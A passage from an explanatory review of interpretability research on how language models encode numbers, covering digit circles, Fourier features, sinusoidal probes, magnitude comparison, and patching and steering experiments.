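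The circular probes also worked to some extent on number words. The Llama 3 8B probes, fitted only on numerals, correctly read 35 of the 51 words from "zero" to "fifty" (68.6%) at layer 14, the best layer. Levy and Geva found that linear probes for individual digits showed similar trends but were less accurate than circular ones.

### Waves of several periods

The clock face for the units digit is a wave that repeats every ten numbers, so its period is ten. Waves with shorter periods have higher frequencies. A Fourier transform splits any sequence of values into waves and measures the strength of each, so researchers can use it to look for other periods.

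Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, studied addition in GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. They first trained the model further on sums of two numbers up to 260, which raised its accuracy to 99.7%. They measured how much each attention and MLP output raised or lowered the model's score for every possible answer from 0 to 520. When they split these scores into waves, the strongest short waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. The model's embedding vectors for number tokens had the same strong periods.

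One example is 15 + 93 = 108. A wave of period 2 can raise the scores of even answers, and a wave of period 10 can raise the scores of 98, 108 and 118. Long waves raise the scores of answers near 108 but can't identify the exact number, because a wave of period 520 that peaks at 108, for example, is less than 1% lower at 98 and 118. Adding the five strongest waves in the model's final scores gives 108 the highest total.

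Zhou and colleagues tested whether the model needs both low-frequency and high-frequency waves by removing one kind or the other from the outputs of the attention layers, the MLPs or both. High-frequency waves here have periods of roughly ten or less.

| Where they removed the waves | Accuracy without low frequencies | Accuracy without high frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 99.1% | 78.4% |
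| MLPs only | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

Without the MLPs' low frequencies, the model usually got the units digit right but missed the answer by 10, 50 or 100. Without attention's high frequencies, the model's answers were less than 6 away from the correct one. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the low frequencies carry the approximate size of the answer and the high frequencies carry remainders, such as whether the answer is even.

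These results concern the answer and come from a model fine-tuned for this one task. The evidence for other models is more limited. Zhou and colleagues found waves with the same periods in Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) when they gave it four worked examples instead of fine-tuning it. GPT-J (six billion parameters) also relied on a few waves.

### A line and four circles

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) combined a magnitude line with circles. They studied GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and modelled the hidden state for a number a as:

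h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

C is a table of fitted coefficients. The first term places the number on a line, and each cosine and sine pair places it on a circle, one for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line with a single circle would trace a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the version with several circles a generalized helix.

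The choice of periods depends partly on the researchers' judgment. They chose 100 because that wave was strong and because people write numbers in base 10. The result of the Fourier transform can also change with the range of numbers. In GPT-J, a strong wave of period 2 appeared when they analysed the 360 numbers from 0 to 359, but not when they added one more. With 361 numbers, period 2 no longer fits a whole number of times, so its strength spreads over neighbouring frequencies.

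To check the fit, they replaced GPT-J's hidden state for the first number with the helix's approximation of it. At the best layer, this raised the model's score for the correct answer by 7.2. The real hidden state raised it by 8.3, circles alone by 6.8, and a smooth nine-term curve without waves by 3.1. A helix fitted to numbers in random order had no useful effect, so the formula can't imitate just any set of vectors.

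The line adds little to the circles here, possibly because the range stops at 99. Over that range, a single sine wave of period 100 accounts for about 61% of the variance in the numbers themselves, so the largest circle already carries much of the information about size. That circle also gives each number its own position, whereas numbers up to 999 would have to share positions.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested how well GPT-J could add with a line alone. Their line for numbers from 0 to 99 had an R² of 0.997, or a typical error of about 1.6. Adding positions on this line gave the right answer for less than 20% of sums below 100, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself. They suggest that models use circles because circles tolerate small errors. Levy and Geva make a similar suggestion about digits, since 1% noise turns 120 into 121 on a magnitude line but is too small to change any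 digit stored separately.

The helix may not describe all the information the model encodes about a number. On three of five other tasks, including dividing by 5 and multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than a general nine-dimensional summary of the hidden states.

### Combining a rough size with remainders

A rough magnitude and a few remainders can together identify a number that none of them could identify alone. For example, if a linear probe estimates 375 to within 5%, and two circular probes give its units and tens digits, only 375 fits all three readings.

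| Information | Numbers still possible |
|---|---|
| Size, to within 5% | about 356 to 394 |
| Units digit is 5 | 365, 375 and 385 |
| Tens digit is 7 | 375 |

The units digit removes more than nine-tenths of the candidates but leaves three that are ten apart: 365, 375 and 385. The tens digit separates these, and a rough reading could be enough to find it. On a circle of period 100, the three numbers lie at 234°, 270° and 306°, so an angle accurate to within 18° is enough to choose 375.

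With that circle available, the linear reading only has to distinguish 375 from 275 and 475, so it can be off by almost 50, or 13%. For numbers near 999, that limit is about 5%. More generally, a reading only has to be accurate to within half the period of the next smaller circle, which supplies the finer detail. A set of rough readings can therefore give an exact number, as long as their errors stay within these limits.

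Probes for short periods can be exactly right and still not identify the number, because they don't measure its overall size. Periods of 2, 5 and 10 give only the last digit, and adding a period of 100 gives the last two. Telling 375 from 275 requires a longer period, the hundreds digit or a magnitude probe. If the error in a reading exceeds its limit, the recovered number can be wrong by a whole period, such as 10 or 100.

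*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a 2026 article by the interpretability company Goodfire, treats it as an open question why a model needs the small circles when the largest already gives every number from 0 to 99 its own position. It suggests that large circles are imprecise. Its example, in Llama 3.1 8B, is the number 17, which sits at 1 on the circle of period 2, at 2 on that of period 5, at 7 on that of period 10 and at 17 on that of period 100. The numbers 16 and 18 are only 3.6° from 17 on the largest circle but on the opposite side from it on the smallest.

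### Sinusoidal probes

Kadlčík and colleagues built the wave pattern into the probe itself. They studied models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, ranging from about 1 to 72 billion parameters, which all have one token for each integer from 0 to 999. They probed the input embeddings, the starting vectors that a model looks up for its tokens. They compared four probes:

| Probe | How it turns an embedding x into a number |
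|---|---|
| Linear | calculates a·x + b and rounds it |
| Log-linear | calculates exp(a·x + b) − 1 and rounds it |
| Sinusoidal | picks the number whose pattern of sines and cosines fits x best |
| Binary | picks the number whose pattern of binary digits fits x best |

The sinusoidal probe gives each candidate number n a score:

score(n) = (W_out sₙ) · (W_in x)

Here sₙ is a fixed list of sine and cosine values for n. W_in and W_out are fitted weights that map the embedding and sₙ into the same 100-dimensional space, where the probe compares them. The probe outputs the number with the highest score. The binary probe works the same way, with the binary digits of n in place of sₙ.

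Each embedding model has only one vector per number, so an ordinary classifier would have no training examples for a number left out of the fit. The sinusoidal probe avoids this problem because it can calculate the wave pattern of any number. Kadlčík and colleagues divided the numbers into 20 groups and tested on each group in turn, using probes fitted on the other 19 and counting all 1,000 numbers as possible answers.

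The sinusoidal probe was the most accurate of the four and was nearly perfect on almost every model. In the Llama 3 model with about one billion parameters, it misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. A reading from the linear or log-linear probe counted as correct only if it was within 0.5 of the true number. To get 90% of numbers right, a linear probe would need a typical error of about 0.3, or an R² of about 0.999999, so it can fail this test and still estimate magnitude well.

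Surprisingly, the embeddings are arranged so regularly that a probe can use the others to work out the value of one it has never seen. Identifying each number wouldn't require this regularity, since a lookup table could match any 1,000 different vectors to their numbers.

Kadlčík and colleagues say their result contradicts Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that models encode numbers linearly, but the two findings are more compatible than that. Each score from the sinusoidal probe is a weighted sum of the embedding's entries, so the probe is linear in the same way as an ordinary linear classifier. It uses many directions instead of one, and a rule sets how the weights vary from number to number. Kadlčík and colleagues also probed single-token embeddings, while Zhu and colleagues probed hidden states for numbers of up to ten digits.

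### The exception of OLMo 2 32B

The sinusoidal probe did poorly on OLMo 2 32B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its embeddings showed little of the regular wave pattern that Kadlčík and colleagues found in the other models, including the smaller OLMo 2 models. Yet the model got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong, similar to OLMo 2 13B.

Accurate arithmetic therefore doesn't require regular waves in the input embeddings. OLMo 2 32B may represent numbers in some other form, or its early layers may turn irregular embeddings into a regular pattern. Probing its hidden states would help distinguish these explanations. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, left out models with more than 30 billion parameters because of hardware limits, so its claim of near-universality doesn't cover OLMo 2 32B, the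 known exception.

### Hidden states and longer numbers

That follow-up extended the method from embeddings to hidden states in ordinary text and introduced a stricter probe. The earlier sinusoidal probe can mix many waves freely. In the new one, each dimension has a single wave with its own fitted strength, frequency and starting point:

score(n) = Σⱼ aⱼ · sin(φⱼ + fⱼn) · zⱼ

Here zⱼ is a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries, fⱼ sets the wave's frequency, φⱼ shifts it along the number line and aⱼ sets its strength. Fitting also penalises the strengths, which favours probes that use few waves. Both versions identified more than 80% of unseen numbers at nearly every layer they were fitted on, and probes fitted on one middle layer also worked well on other middle layers.

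The paper also compared the embeddings of eight models and found that they all had the same 63 strongest frequencies. It chose 63 because that was the largest number at which all the models agreed, which makes the agreement look somewhat stronger than it is. Agreement on so many frequencies is still very unlikely to be chance, and the paper did not find it for other tokens. The helix's four periods are therefore a simplification of what the embeddings contain.

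Llama 3.2 1B splits a number such as 4812 into two tokens, 481 and 2. Sinusoidal probes could usually read both from the hidden state at the second token. If the model represented the two tokens as waves along the same directions, the waves would add together and be hard to separate. The probes' success suggests that the model uses at least partly different directions for tokens at different distances from the position being read.

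Reading the value of each piece gives the exact number only if the pieces' lengths are also known. The values 481 and 2 could come from 4,812 or, if the second piece is 002, from 481,002. Since the probes also fail to recover the earlier pieces of longer numbers, the evidence for exact recovery is strongest for numbers below 1,000 and weak for very long ones. Nobody has shown that the eight-digit numbers in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, which Mistral 7B splits into one token per digit, can be recovered exactly from the activations at the last digit.

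### Digit circles and waves compared

The digit and periodic accounts are equivalent for the units digit, because a circular probe for that digit is also a probe for a wave of period 10. In 375, the units digit is 5, which sits at 180° on a circle of ten digits. A wave of period 10 is also at 180° when it reaches 375, after 37.5 turns.

The accounts differ on the tens digit. If the model stores the digit itself, 370 and 379 share one position on the tens circle, and the position jumps at 380. If it stores a smooth wave of period 100 instead, 370 and 379 are 32° apart, while 379 and 380 are only 3.6° apart. Levy and Geva's probe would recover the tens digit in both cases. On a smooth wave without noise, its error would be at most 16°, and it can tolerate 18°.

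Kantamneni and Tegmark found some evidence for a smooth wave in GPT-J. They fitted a circle of period 100 to the numbers up to 99 that don't end in 3, then placed the numbers that do end in 3 on it. These landed roughly where they would on a smooth wave, with 93 between 89 and 95. A more direct test would check where a circular probe makes errors. If the wave is smooth, errors in the tens digit should occur mainly for numbers ending in 0 or 9, which are closest to the points where the tens digit changes. If the model stores the tens digit separately, the last digit should make little difference to the error rate.

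The relative strengths of the waves also offer some evidence about how a model represents the last digit. Any pattern that depends only on the last digit is a sum of waves with periods of 10, 5, 3⅓, 2.5 and 2. These waves would all be about equally strong if the model treated the ten digits as unrelated labels, while a single circle for the digit would produce only the wave of period 10. Zhou and colleagues list every one of these periods except 3⅓ as strong in GPT-2-XL, which puts the model between the two cases.

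Neither account fully explains why the number of digits matters. In GPT-J, the main direction of variation breaks sharply at 100, and Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the model represents three-digit numbers differently. Levy and Geva's map of Llama 3 8B similarly shows two half-circles, one for the numbers up to 99 and one for the rest. Smooth waves in a number's value would not break at 100. The simplest reading is that digit circles and waves largely describe the same repeating structure, which also reflects how people write numbers.

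### Whether the probe supplies the structure

A probe that assumes a wave pattern might find one in any set of vectors. Kadlčík and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the embeddings among the numbers and, separately, by replacing them with random vectors. Accuracy fell to zero in both cases, so the sinusoidal probe can't recover unseen numbers unless the vectors vary with the numbers in some regular way.

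Shuffling destroys every kind of order, including a plain magnitude line, so this control doesn't show that the regularity consists of waves. The binary probe is a more specific comparison. It has the same general design but did worse, which suggests that the wave pattern matters and not just the freedom to choose among 1,000 candidates. The comparison isn't perfectly even, though, because the binary probe has fewer patterns to combine. Ten binary digits are enough for every number up to 999.

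A probe's design can also make a model seem to lack information it has. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* tested its new probe on days of the week and months, leaving out one item at a time. In every model, the probe identified six of the seven days and 11 of the 12 months, missing only the first item in each list, Monday and January. When the researchers reversed the lists, it missed Sunday and December instead. They suspect that the probe has a blind spot at zero, so the errors probably don't reflect how the models represent Monday or January.

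Embeddings can contain a strong wave pattern even when a linear probe can't read remainders from them. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of model with about 300 million parameters on the same ten billion tokens of web text. The embeddings of a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, both developed strong waves of periods 2, 5 and 10. A linear probe identified the units digit from the transformer's embeddings about 87% of the time, but it did no better than guessing with the LSTM's, even though the LSTM's wave of period 10 was stronger.

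A strong wave of period 10 means that the average vectors for numbers ending in 0, 1, 2 and so on differ. Individual numbers can still vary so much around these averages that the groups overlap, and Fu and colleagues prove that this can happen however strong the wave is. They also found the same three periods in a count of how often each number appears in the training text, so the text alone can produce a wave pattern. When they replaced the numbers in the training text at random while keeping each number's overall frequency the same, the waves remained but the probes' accuracy fell to chance.

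Fu and colleagues criticise earlier work, including a 2024 paper that some of them wrote with Zhou, for inferring remainders from wave patterns alone. That criticism doesn't apply to the experiments in which Zhou and colleagues changed the model's answers by removing waves, or to probes that recover unseen numbers. With such probes, Fu and colleagues could read remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly in models ranging from 124 million to 671 billion parameters.

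## Reading which of two numbers is larger

A model can pick the larger of two numbers from rough magnitudes alone, unless the numbers are close. It could also compare digits from the left, or compute the order and store it separately from both magnitudes. Researchers have looked for this order in hidden states and compared it with the models' answers.

### Three ways to recover the order

*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* tests three methods on seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each question asks for the larger of two numbers, one of them in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580.

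- To compare two magnitudes, a probe estimates log₂ a at the last token of a and log₂ b at the last token of b. The number with the higher estimate counts as the larger.
- To estimate the ratio, a probe at the last token of the prompt predicts log₂(a/b). A positive estimate means that a is larger.
- To classify the order directly, a logistic regression at the last token of the prompt estimates the probability that a is larger.

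The classifier has the form:

P(a > b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + c))

The sum w·h + c has the same form as a linear probe's prediction, and the classifier picks a when it is positive.

The first method only needs the model to hold each magnitude separately. The other two read the end of the prompt, where the model may already have compared the numbers. The difference matters most for close pairs such as 5.7 × 10² and 580, where log₂(a/b) is only −0.025 and small errors in two separate estimates can easily reverse the order.

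The dataset has 1,400 pairs for each length from 2 to 9 digits. The researchers used 8,000 pairs for training, 1,600 for validation and 1,600 for testing.

### Close and distant numbers

Comparing two probed magnitudes works well when the numbers are far apart. In all seven models, accuracy drops when the numbers differ by less than a factor of 2, and it falls to chance when the log₂ ratio is below 0.2, meaning the numbers differ by less than about 15%.

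This is worse than the probe's median error of 2.3% in Mistral 7B would suggest. If those errors followed a bell curve, the probe should order two numbers 7% apart correctly about 92% of the time. A minority of very large errors would lower that figure but still leave it above chance. The 2.3% comes from tests on whole numbers, while the comparisons used decimals, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

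The ratio probe is more accurate than the two separate estimates at every ratio. The direct classifier does about as well as the ratio probe in three models and much better in the other four, especially on close pairs. The paper infers that those four models carry out the comparison internally. However, the classifier could do better with the same information because of how it is fitted. Close pairs influence its weights most, whereas the ratio probe is fitted to predict every ratio, including those where the order is obvious.

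The classifier becomes accurate at later layers than the magnitude probes do, as one would expect if the model first works out the two magnitudes and then compares them.

At its best layer, the classifier was right on 93.5% to 98.9% of test pairs, depending on the model. Comparing leading digits alone could account for much of this accuracy. The two numbers in a pair appear to have the same number of digits. If they are spread evenly, their leading digits differ in eight pairs out of nine, so a rule that compared only those digits and guessed when they matched would be right 94.4% of the time. Accuracy on close pairs is therefore better evidence of a precise comparison than the overall score.

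### The gap between probes and answers

The models' own answers were much less accurate than the classifiers' predictions. The table gives both accuracies, along with the results of a fine-tuning experiment described below.

| Model | Classifier | Model's answer | Answer after fine-tuning | Answer after fine-tuning with the probe's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.6% | 57.8% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
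| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4% | 64.2% | 84.1% | 95.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 98.4% | 50.8% | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 94.8% | 55.1% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 96.4% | 50.0% | 95.7% | 99.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 93.5% | 53.4% | 87.8% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.9% | 70.0% | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| Average | 96.4% | 57.3% | 91.6% | 94.8% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, whose hidden states are not public, answered 94% correctly. The mixed notation seems to cause much of the difficulty, since the paper reports 100% accuracy when both numbers use the same notation.

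The prompt also caused some of the errors. It began with a worked example that asked whether 9.9 × 10² or 100 is larger and answered 9.9 × 10². Llama-2-7B and Mistral 7B almost always chose the second number in the test question, regardless of the values. When the researchers swapped the numbers in the example, Llama-2 always chose the first number instead, and Mistral's choices also shifted, though less. The paper attributes this to the models copying the position of the example's answer, which it describes as originally second. The printed prompt has that answer first, so the exact pattern is unclear. A score near 50% from a model that ignores the values is weak evidence of whether it can compare them.

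All the models improved, and Llama-2 and Mistral lost their position bias, when given up to five worked examples whose correct answers alternated in position. But when the numbers were within about 7% of each other, the open models were still near chance, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini reached 75% to 85% accuracy.

The comparison also favours the probe, which learns from 8,000 labelled pairs, while the model sees one example. Fine-tuning the models on the same pairs raised their average accuracy from 57.3% to 91.6%, closing nearly nine-tenths of the gap. Most of the original gap therefore reflects how well the models had learned this question format.

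### Fine-tuning with the probe's loss

The researchers then tested whether improving the hidden states would improve the answers. They fine-tuned each model again, this time adding the classifier's error to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = answer loss + 0.02 × classifier loss

The classifier read activations from a layer 90% of the way through the model and was trained together with the model. Average accuracy rose from 91.6% with ordinary fine-tuning to 94.8%, cutting errors by more than a third. The paper's abstract wrongly describes this 3.22-point gain as an improvement over base models.

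Half of the total gain came from one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got about ten fewer questions right out of 1,600, and Llama-2-7B got about two more right. Differences that small could easily be due to chance.

The experiment supports the claim that an extra training signal inside the model can help it answer. This is narrower than the paper's conclusion that better internal knowledge causes better answers. The classifier's target is which number is larger, so its loss trains the model on the answer a second time and doesn't directly reward a more precise magnitude. When the researchers added a loss for log-magnitude instead, the answers did not improve. They suggest that the magnitudes were already accurate enough on this dataset.

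They also chose the loss weight, layer and learning rate that gave the best answers on the validation set, which may have favoured the version with the extra loss. Training the classifier on an unrelated property, such as whether the number *a* is even, would help show whether the content of the extra signal matters.

Across the seven models, those with better probes in the first three layers also gave better answers. This is weak evidence of a causal link, because the two models with the best answers are both based on Qwen and may share other advantages. The classifier's accuracy at its best layer doesn't follow the same pattern, since Llama-2-7B had one of the best classifiers but nearly the worst answers.

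### From two magnitudes to one answer

Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, traced the comparison through Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 28 layers. They asked for the maximum of two numbers in ordinary notation, after one worked example. The model answered all 8,010 ordered pairs of different two-digit numbers correctly. They describe four steps:

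1. By layer 13, a single direction at each number's last digit tracks that number's magnitude.
2. In layer 14, an attention head copies the first number's magnitude to the second number's last digit and places it on a new direction, almost at right angles to the second number's.
3. Neurons in the layer's MLP compare the two numbers within limited ranges.
4. Neurons in layer 15 combine these partial comparisons into one direction that records which position holds the larger number.

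After the copying step, the relevant part of the hidden state is a sum:

v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂)

Here y₁ and y₂ are the numbers, v₁ and v₂ are the two directions, and f₁ and f₂ are increasing functions. The sum maps each pair of numbers to a point on a plane, where a straight line separates the pairs whose first number is larger from the rest. A linear classifier can find that line even before the model has finished comparing the numbers.

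Hindupur and colleagues tested this account with activation patching. When they copied the state from a run on 60 and 10 into a run on 3 and 10, the model answered 3, not 60. The patch had transferred the information that the first number was larger, but not that number's value. Replacing only the magnitude direction at the first number in layer 13 produced the predicted answer in 94% of held-out cases.

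These replacements show that the directions are enough to change the answer, but Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that the model might be able to compare numbers without them. The numbers in each test pair also had different leading digits and were more than 10 apart, so comparing only the tens digits would order every pair correctly. The interventions therefore do not show that the model uses the same directions to compare 47 with 48.

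### Weber fractions

If a model compares noisy positions on a logarithmic scale, its accuracy should depend on the ratio between the numbers. Psychologists measure sensitivity to this ratio with the Weber fraction, the smallest relative difference at which someone can reliably tell two quantities apart. A Weber fraction of 0.20 means the quantities have to differ by about 20%.

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* tests number comparison in three instruction-tuned models, using 1,500 comparisons between expressions such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". The larger quantity was between 1.05 and 3 times the smaller.

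| Model | Accuracy | Weber fraction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 78.5% | 0.20 | 0.04 to 0.36 |
| Mistral 7B | 74.8% | 0.53 | not given |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.9% | 0.18 | 0.04 to 1.53 |

The paper gives a typical human range of 0.10 to 0.25 and places Llama and Qwen within it, but the intervals for both models are too wide to establish this. Mistral's accuracy followed the absolute difference between the numbers more closely than their ratio.

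Llama's accuracy also changes too little with the ratio to fit a simple noisy scale. It was 75.2% at a ratio of 1.05 and 89.2% at a ratio of 3. If a Weber fraction of 0.20 marks the point of 75% accuracy, a common convention, bell-curve noise would give about 57% at the smaller ratio and almost 100% at the larger one. Llama may have converted some expressions exactly and misread others, or let the order of the options influence its choice. The Weber fraction corrects for position bias, but these raw accuracies may not.

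Position bias certainly affected Mistral. On a control task with numbers in ordinary digits, such as 47 and 83, it scored 50%, which Cacioli interprets as a sign that it cannot use its magnitudes to compare numbers. But in another experiment in the paper, Mistral scored 99.4% when comparing numbers in ordinary digits, so the failure seems specific to the prompt or answer format.

Hu and colleagues also report a ratio effect for the numbers 1 to 9, but in the similarity of hidden states rather than in a model's choices.

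### Numbers that differ in one digit

Levy and Geva designed a comparison task in which a model would make different errors if it represented numbers as points on a magnitude line than if it represented their digits separately. They asked Llama 3 8B for the larger of two numbers from 0 to 999 that differ in only one digit, such as 121 and 171.

| Digit that differs | Example | Difference in value | Accuracy |
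|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 831 and 833 | 1 to 9 | 94% |
| Tens | 813 and 833 | 10 to 90 | 97% |
| Hundreds | 633 and 833 | 100 to 900 | 92% |

Llama was slightly more accurate on pairs that differ in the units digit, such as 831 and 833, than on pairs that differ in the hundreds digit, such as 633 and 833. This is strong evidence that it did not compare two rough magnitudes, because 831 and 833 would then be almost impossible to tell apart, while 633 and 833 would be easy. Levy and Geva take the similar error rates as a sign that the model represents each digit separately.

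Separate digits don't explain why the hundreds pairs were the hardest. One possible reason is that a fifth of them compare a number below 100 with a longer one, such as 33 with 133. The reported totals don't show whether the errors were concentrated in those pairs.

These errors also qualify the 100% accuracy on same-notation comparisons in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*. Pairs that differ in only one digit are rare in a random sample, so a model could compare random pairs perfectly and still make mistakes on them. The two studies also used different prompts.

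A model may compare numbers differently depending on how they are written. It can compare the digits of 831 and 833 place by place. With 5.7 × 10² and 580, it first has to use the exponent to line up the digits, so a rough magnitude may be more useful.

### Quantities with units

Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m poses a similar problem, because the larger numeral belongs to the shorter length. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, tested seven Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They measured how close each comparison was with a margin:

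margin = (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the numerals, and s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of the units. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, using base-10 logarithms, the numerals contribute 1.96 and the units contribute −2. The margin is −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly longer.

Accuracy was high for large margins and dropped sharply for margins near zero. A model that converted both quantities to a common scale and compared rough magnitudes would show the same pattern. To look for a simpler explanation, Sasaki and colleagues fitted linear models that predicted how strongly Qwen3-4B-Base preferred one answer. For metric lengths with a margin between −0.2 and 0.2, the margin explained only 2% of the variation in preference, while simple cues about which numeral and which unit were larger explained 76%.

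The 2% is unsurprising, because the margin hardly varies within such a narrow band. The 76% is better evidence that the model relies on rough cues, which conflict in cases like 110 cm and 1.2 m. But the way Sasaki and colleagues measured preference may inflate that figure. They averaged each answer's log-probability over its tokens, so a longer numeral can score well just because its later digits are easy to copy from the question.

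Their results also suggest caution about an earlier finding by Cacioli, in which Llama and Mistral models scored at chance when comparing durations or distances in mixed units. Cacioli had planned to repeat the test with a single unit but did not. The chance scores may therefore reflect trouble with the prompt or with converting units, rather than an inability to compare durations or distances.

### Comparing facts the model has to recall

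In some comparisons, the numbers do not appear in the question. El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, asked instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B questions such as whether one person was born before another. To answer by comparing the dates, the model has to retrieve both birth years. The researchers recorded the hidden state at the last token of each name and used partial least squares to predict the birth year from five directions in that state. They did the same for death years and the latitudes of places, and R² was above 0.8 for all three.

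The model's answers were less reliable. With the best of ten prompts, it was right about 75% of the time for birth and death years and 56% for latitudes, even though the questions used only facts it had recalled correctly when asked directly. If birth years and the probe's readings followed bell curves, a probe with an R² of 0.8 would order about 85% of random pairs correctly. As with mixed notation, comparisons based on the hidden states may be more accurate than the model's answers.

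El-Shangiti and colleagues then steered the model by adding the first of the five directions to the hidden state at the second name. This changed the answers to questions about birth and death years far more often than adding a random direction did, but only in roughly the first half of the layers. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B gave similar results for birth years. For latitude, steering had little more effect than adding a random direction, perhaps because the model was already close to guessing.

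The measure counts every changed answer, in either direction. Steering could therefore score well by disrupting the model's recall of the second person instead of shifting that person's birth year. A stricter test would check the direction of each change. If the question is whether the first person was born earlier, steering the second person's birth year later should turn "no" into "yes" and rarely do the reverse.

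## Testing whether the model uses the magnitude

A probe can read a magnitude that the model never uses. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the magnitude inside the model, through patching or steering, and check whether the output changes to match.

### How patching and steering work

Activation patching moves a hidden state from one run of a model into another. Zhu and colleagues used it on four-digit additions in Mistral 7B, in three steps:

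1. Run the model on a question, such as 5678 + 1234, and record its answer, 6912.
2. Change the first number to 9999, run the model again, and record the new answer, 11233, along with the hidden states.
3. Run the original question once more, but replace the hidden state at one token and one layer with the state from step 2. Record the patched answer.

They measure how far the patch moved the answer:

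effect = |patched answer − original answer| / |changed answer − original answer|

An effect of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and an effect of 1 usually means that it did as much as changing the number in the prompt.

A patch replaces the whole hidden state, so a change in the answer doesn't show which part of the state caused it. Choosing the right pairs of numbers can help separate the effect of magnitude from the effect of digits. For example, 5999 and 6000 are almost the same size but share no digits, while 5678 and 9678 share three digits but differ greatly in size. Patching also needs a baseline at tokens that can't contain the relevant information, where it should not change the answer.

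Steering needs no second question. Researchers take the weights w of a linear probe, scale them to length 1 to get a direction d, and add a multiple of d to the hidden state as the model runs:

h′ = h + αd, where d = w/‖w‖

This raises the probe's reading by α‖w‖, but the model's output may not change to match. Any large enough vector can disturb a model, so researchers compare the result with the effect of random vectors of the same length. They can also shift the activations in the opposite direction, which should reverse the effect. Random vectors are a weak baseline because hidden states vary mostly along a limited number of directions, and a random vector has only a small component along them. A direction that encodes an unrelated property is a stronger baseline.

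Steering can also fail even if the model uses the magnitude, because the best direction for reading a number isn't always the best one for changing it. Suppose one entry of the hidden state, h₁, holds the magnitude plus some effect of the surrounding text, and another entry, h₂, holds only the effect of the text. The best probe is h₁ − h₂, which cancels the text's effect. Increasing the number by 1 would raise h₁ by 1 and leave h₂ unchanged. Steering along the probe's direction to raise the reading by 1 would instead raise h₁ by only 0.5 and lower h₂ by 0.5, which also alters the information about the text.

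### Patching one digit at a time

Mistral 7B reads one digit per token, so Zhu and colleagues could patch the digits of 5678 separately. These are their results at layer 8:

| Digit patched | Value readable in the new state | Model's answer | Equivalent sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | | 6912 | 5678 + 1234 |
| 5 → 9 | 9 | 10912 | 9678 + 1234 |
| 6 → 9 | 99 | 7212 | 5978 + 1234 |
| 7 → 9 | 999 | 6932 | 5698 + 1234 |
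| 8 → 9 | 9999 | 6913 | 5679 + 1234 |

The last row is the most informative because the new state comes from the end of 9999, where a probe can read the value of the whole number. If the model took the first number's magnitude from this state, its answer should have been close to 11233. Instead, the answer rose by 1, as if only the last digit had changed. Researchers usually fit their magnitude probes at the last digit, so these probes may be reading a value that the model doesn't use when it adds.

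This evidence has two weaknesses. The model could have rebuilt the magnitude after layer 8, because later layers can still bring in information from the unpatched digits 5, 6 and 7. Replacing the state at the last digit in every later layer as well would prevent this. Zhu and colleagues also found that patching the last digit in early layers had a larger effect than they expected, and they could not explain why.

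Their effect measure depends heavily on place value. In this example, the effect is 0.93 for the first digit and 0.0002 for the last, although both patches changed the answer exactly as changing the digit should. A small but systematic change can therefore score near zero. This is less of a problem when testing for magnitude, because an answer based on the patched magnitude would change by thousands.

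Patching non-number tokens hardly changed the answer, except at the last token of the prompt, but this test is weaker than it may seem. For tokens before the first number, the result was guaranteed, because their hidden states can't reflect a number that comes later. Only tokens after the first number could have changed the answer, but the model might keep copies of the value at several of them, and replacing one copy would leave the others intact. Patching all of them together would be a stricter test.

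The effects also depended on the layer. Before layer 14, patching the number's own digits changed the answer and patching the last token mostly didn't. After layer 20, the pattern reversed. Mistral 7B therefore seems to move the information it uses to answer from the digits to the last token between these layers.

### Steering the answer to a sum

Zhu and colleagues then steered Mistral 7B using the probes for its own answer. They added each layer's probe direction, with α set to 2, at the last token of the prompt and at every token the model generated. They tried different sets of six consecutive layers on 1,000 questions. Steering layers 14 to 19 worked best. It raised the answer in 73% of cases, far more often than a baseline that lengthened the hidden state without changing its direction.

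Their example is 2936 + 3519, which the model normally answers correctly:

| Layers steered | Output |
|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | a meaningless string of characters |
| 14 to 19 | 12515 |
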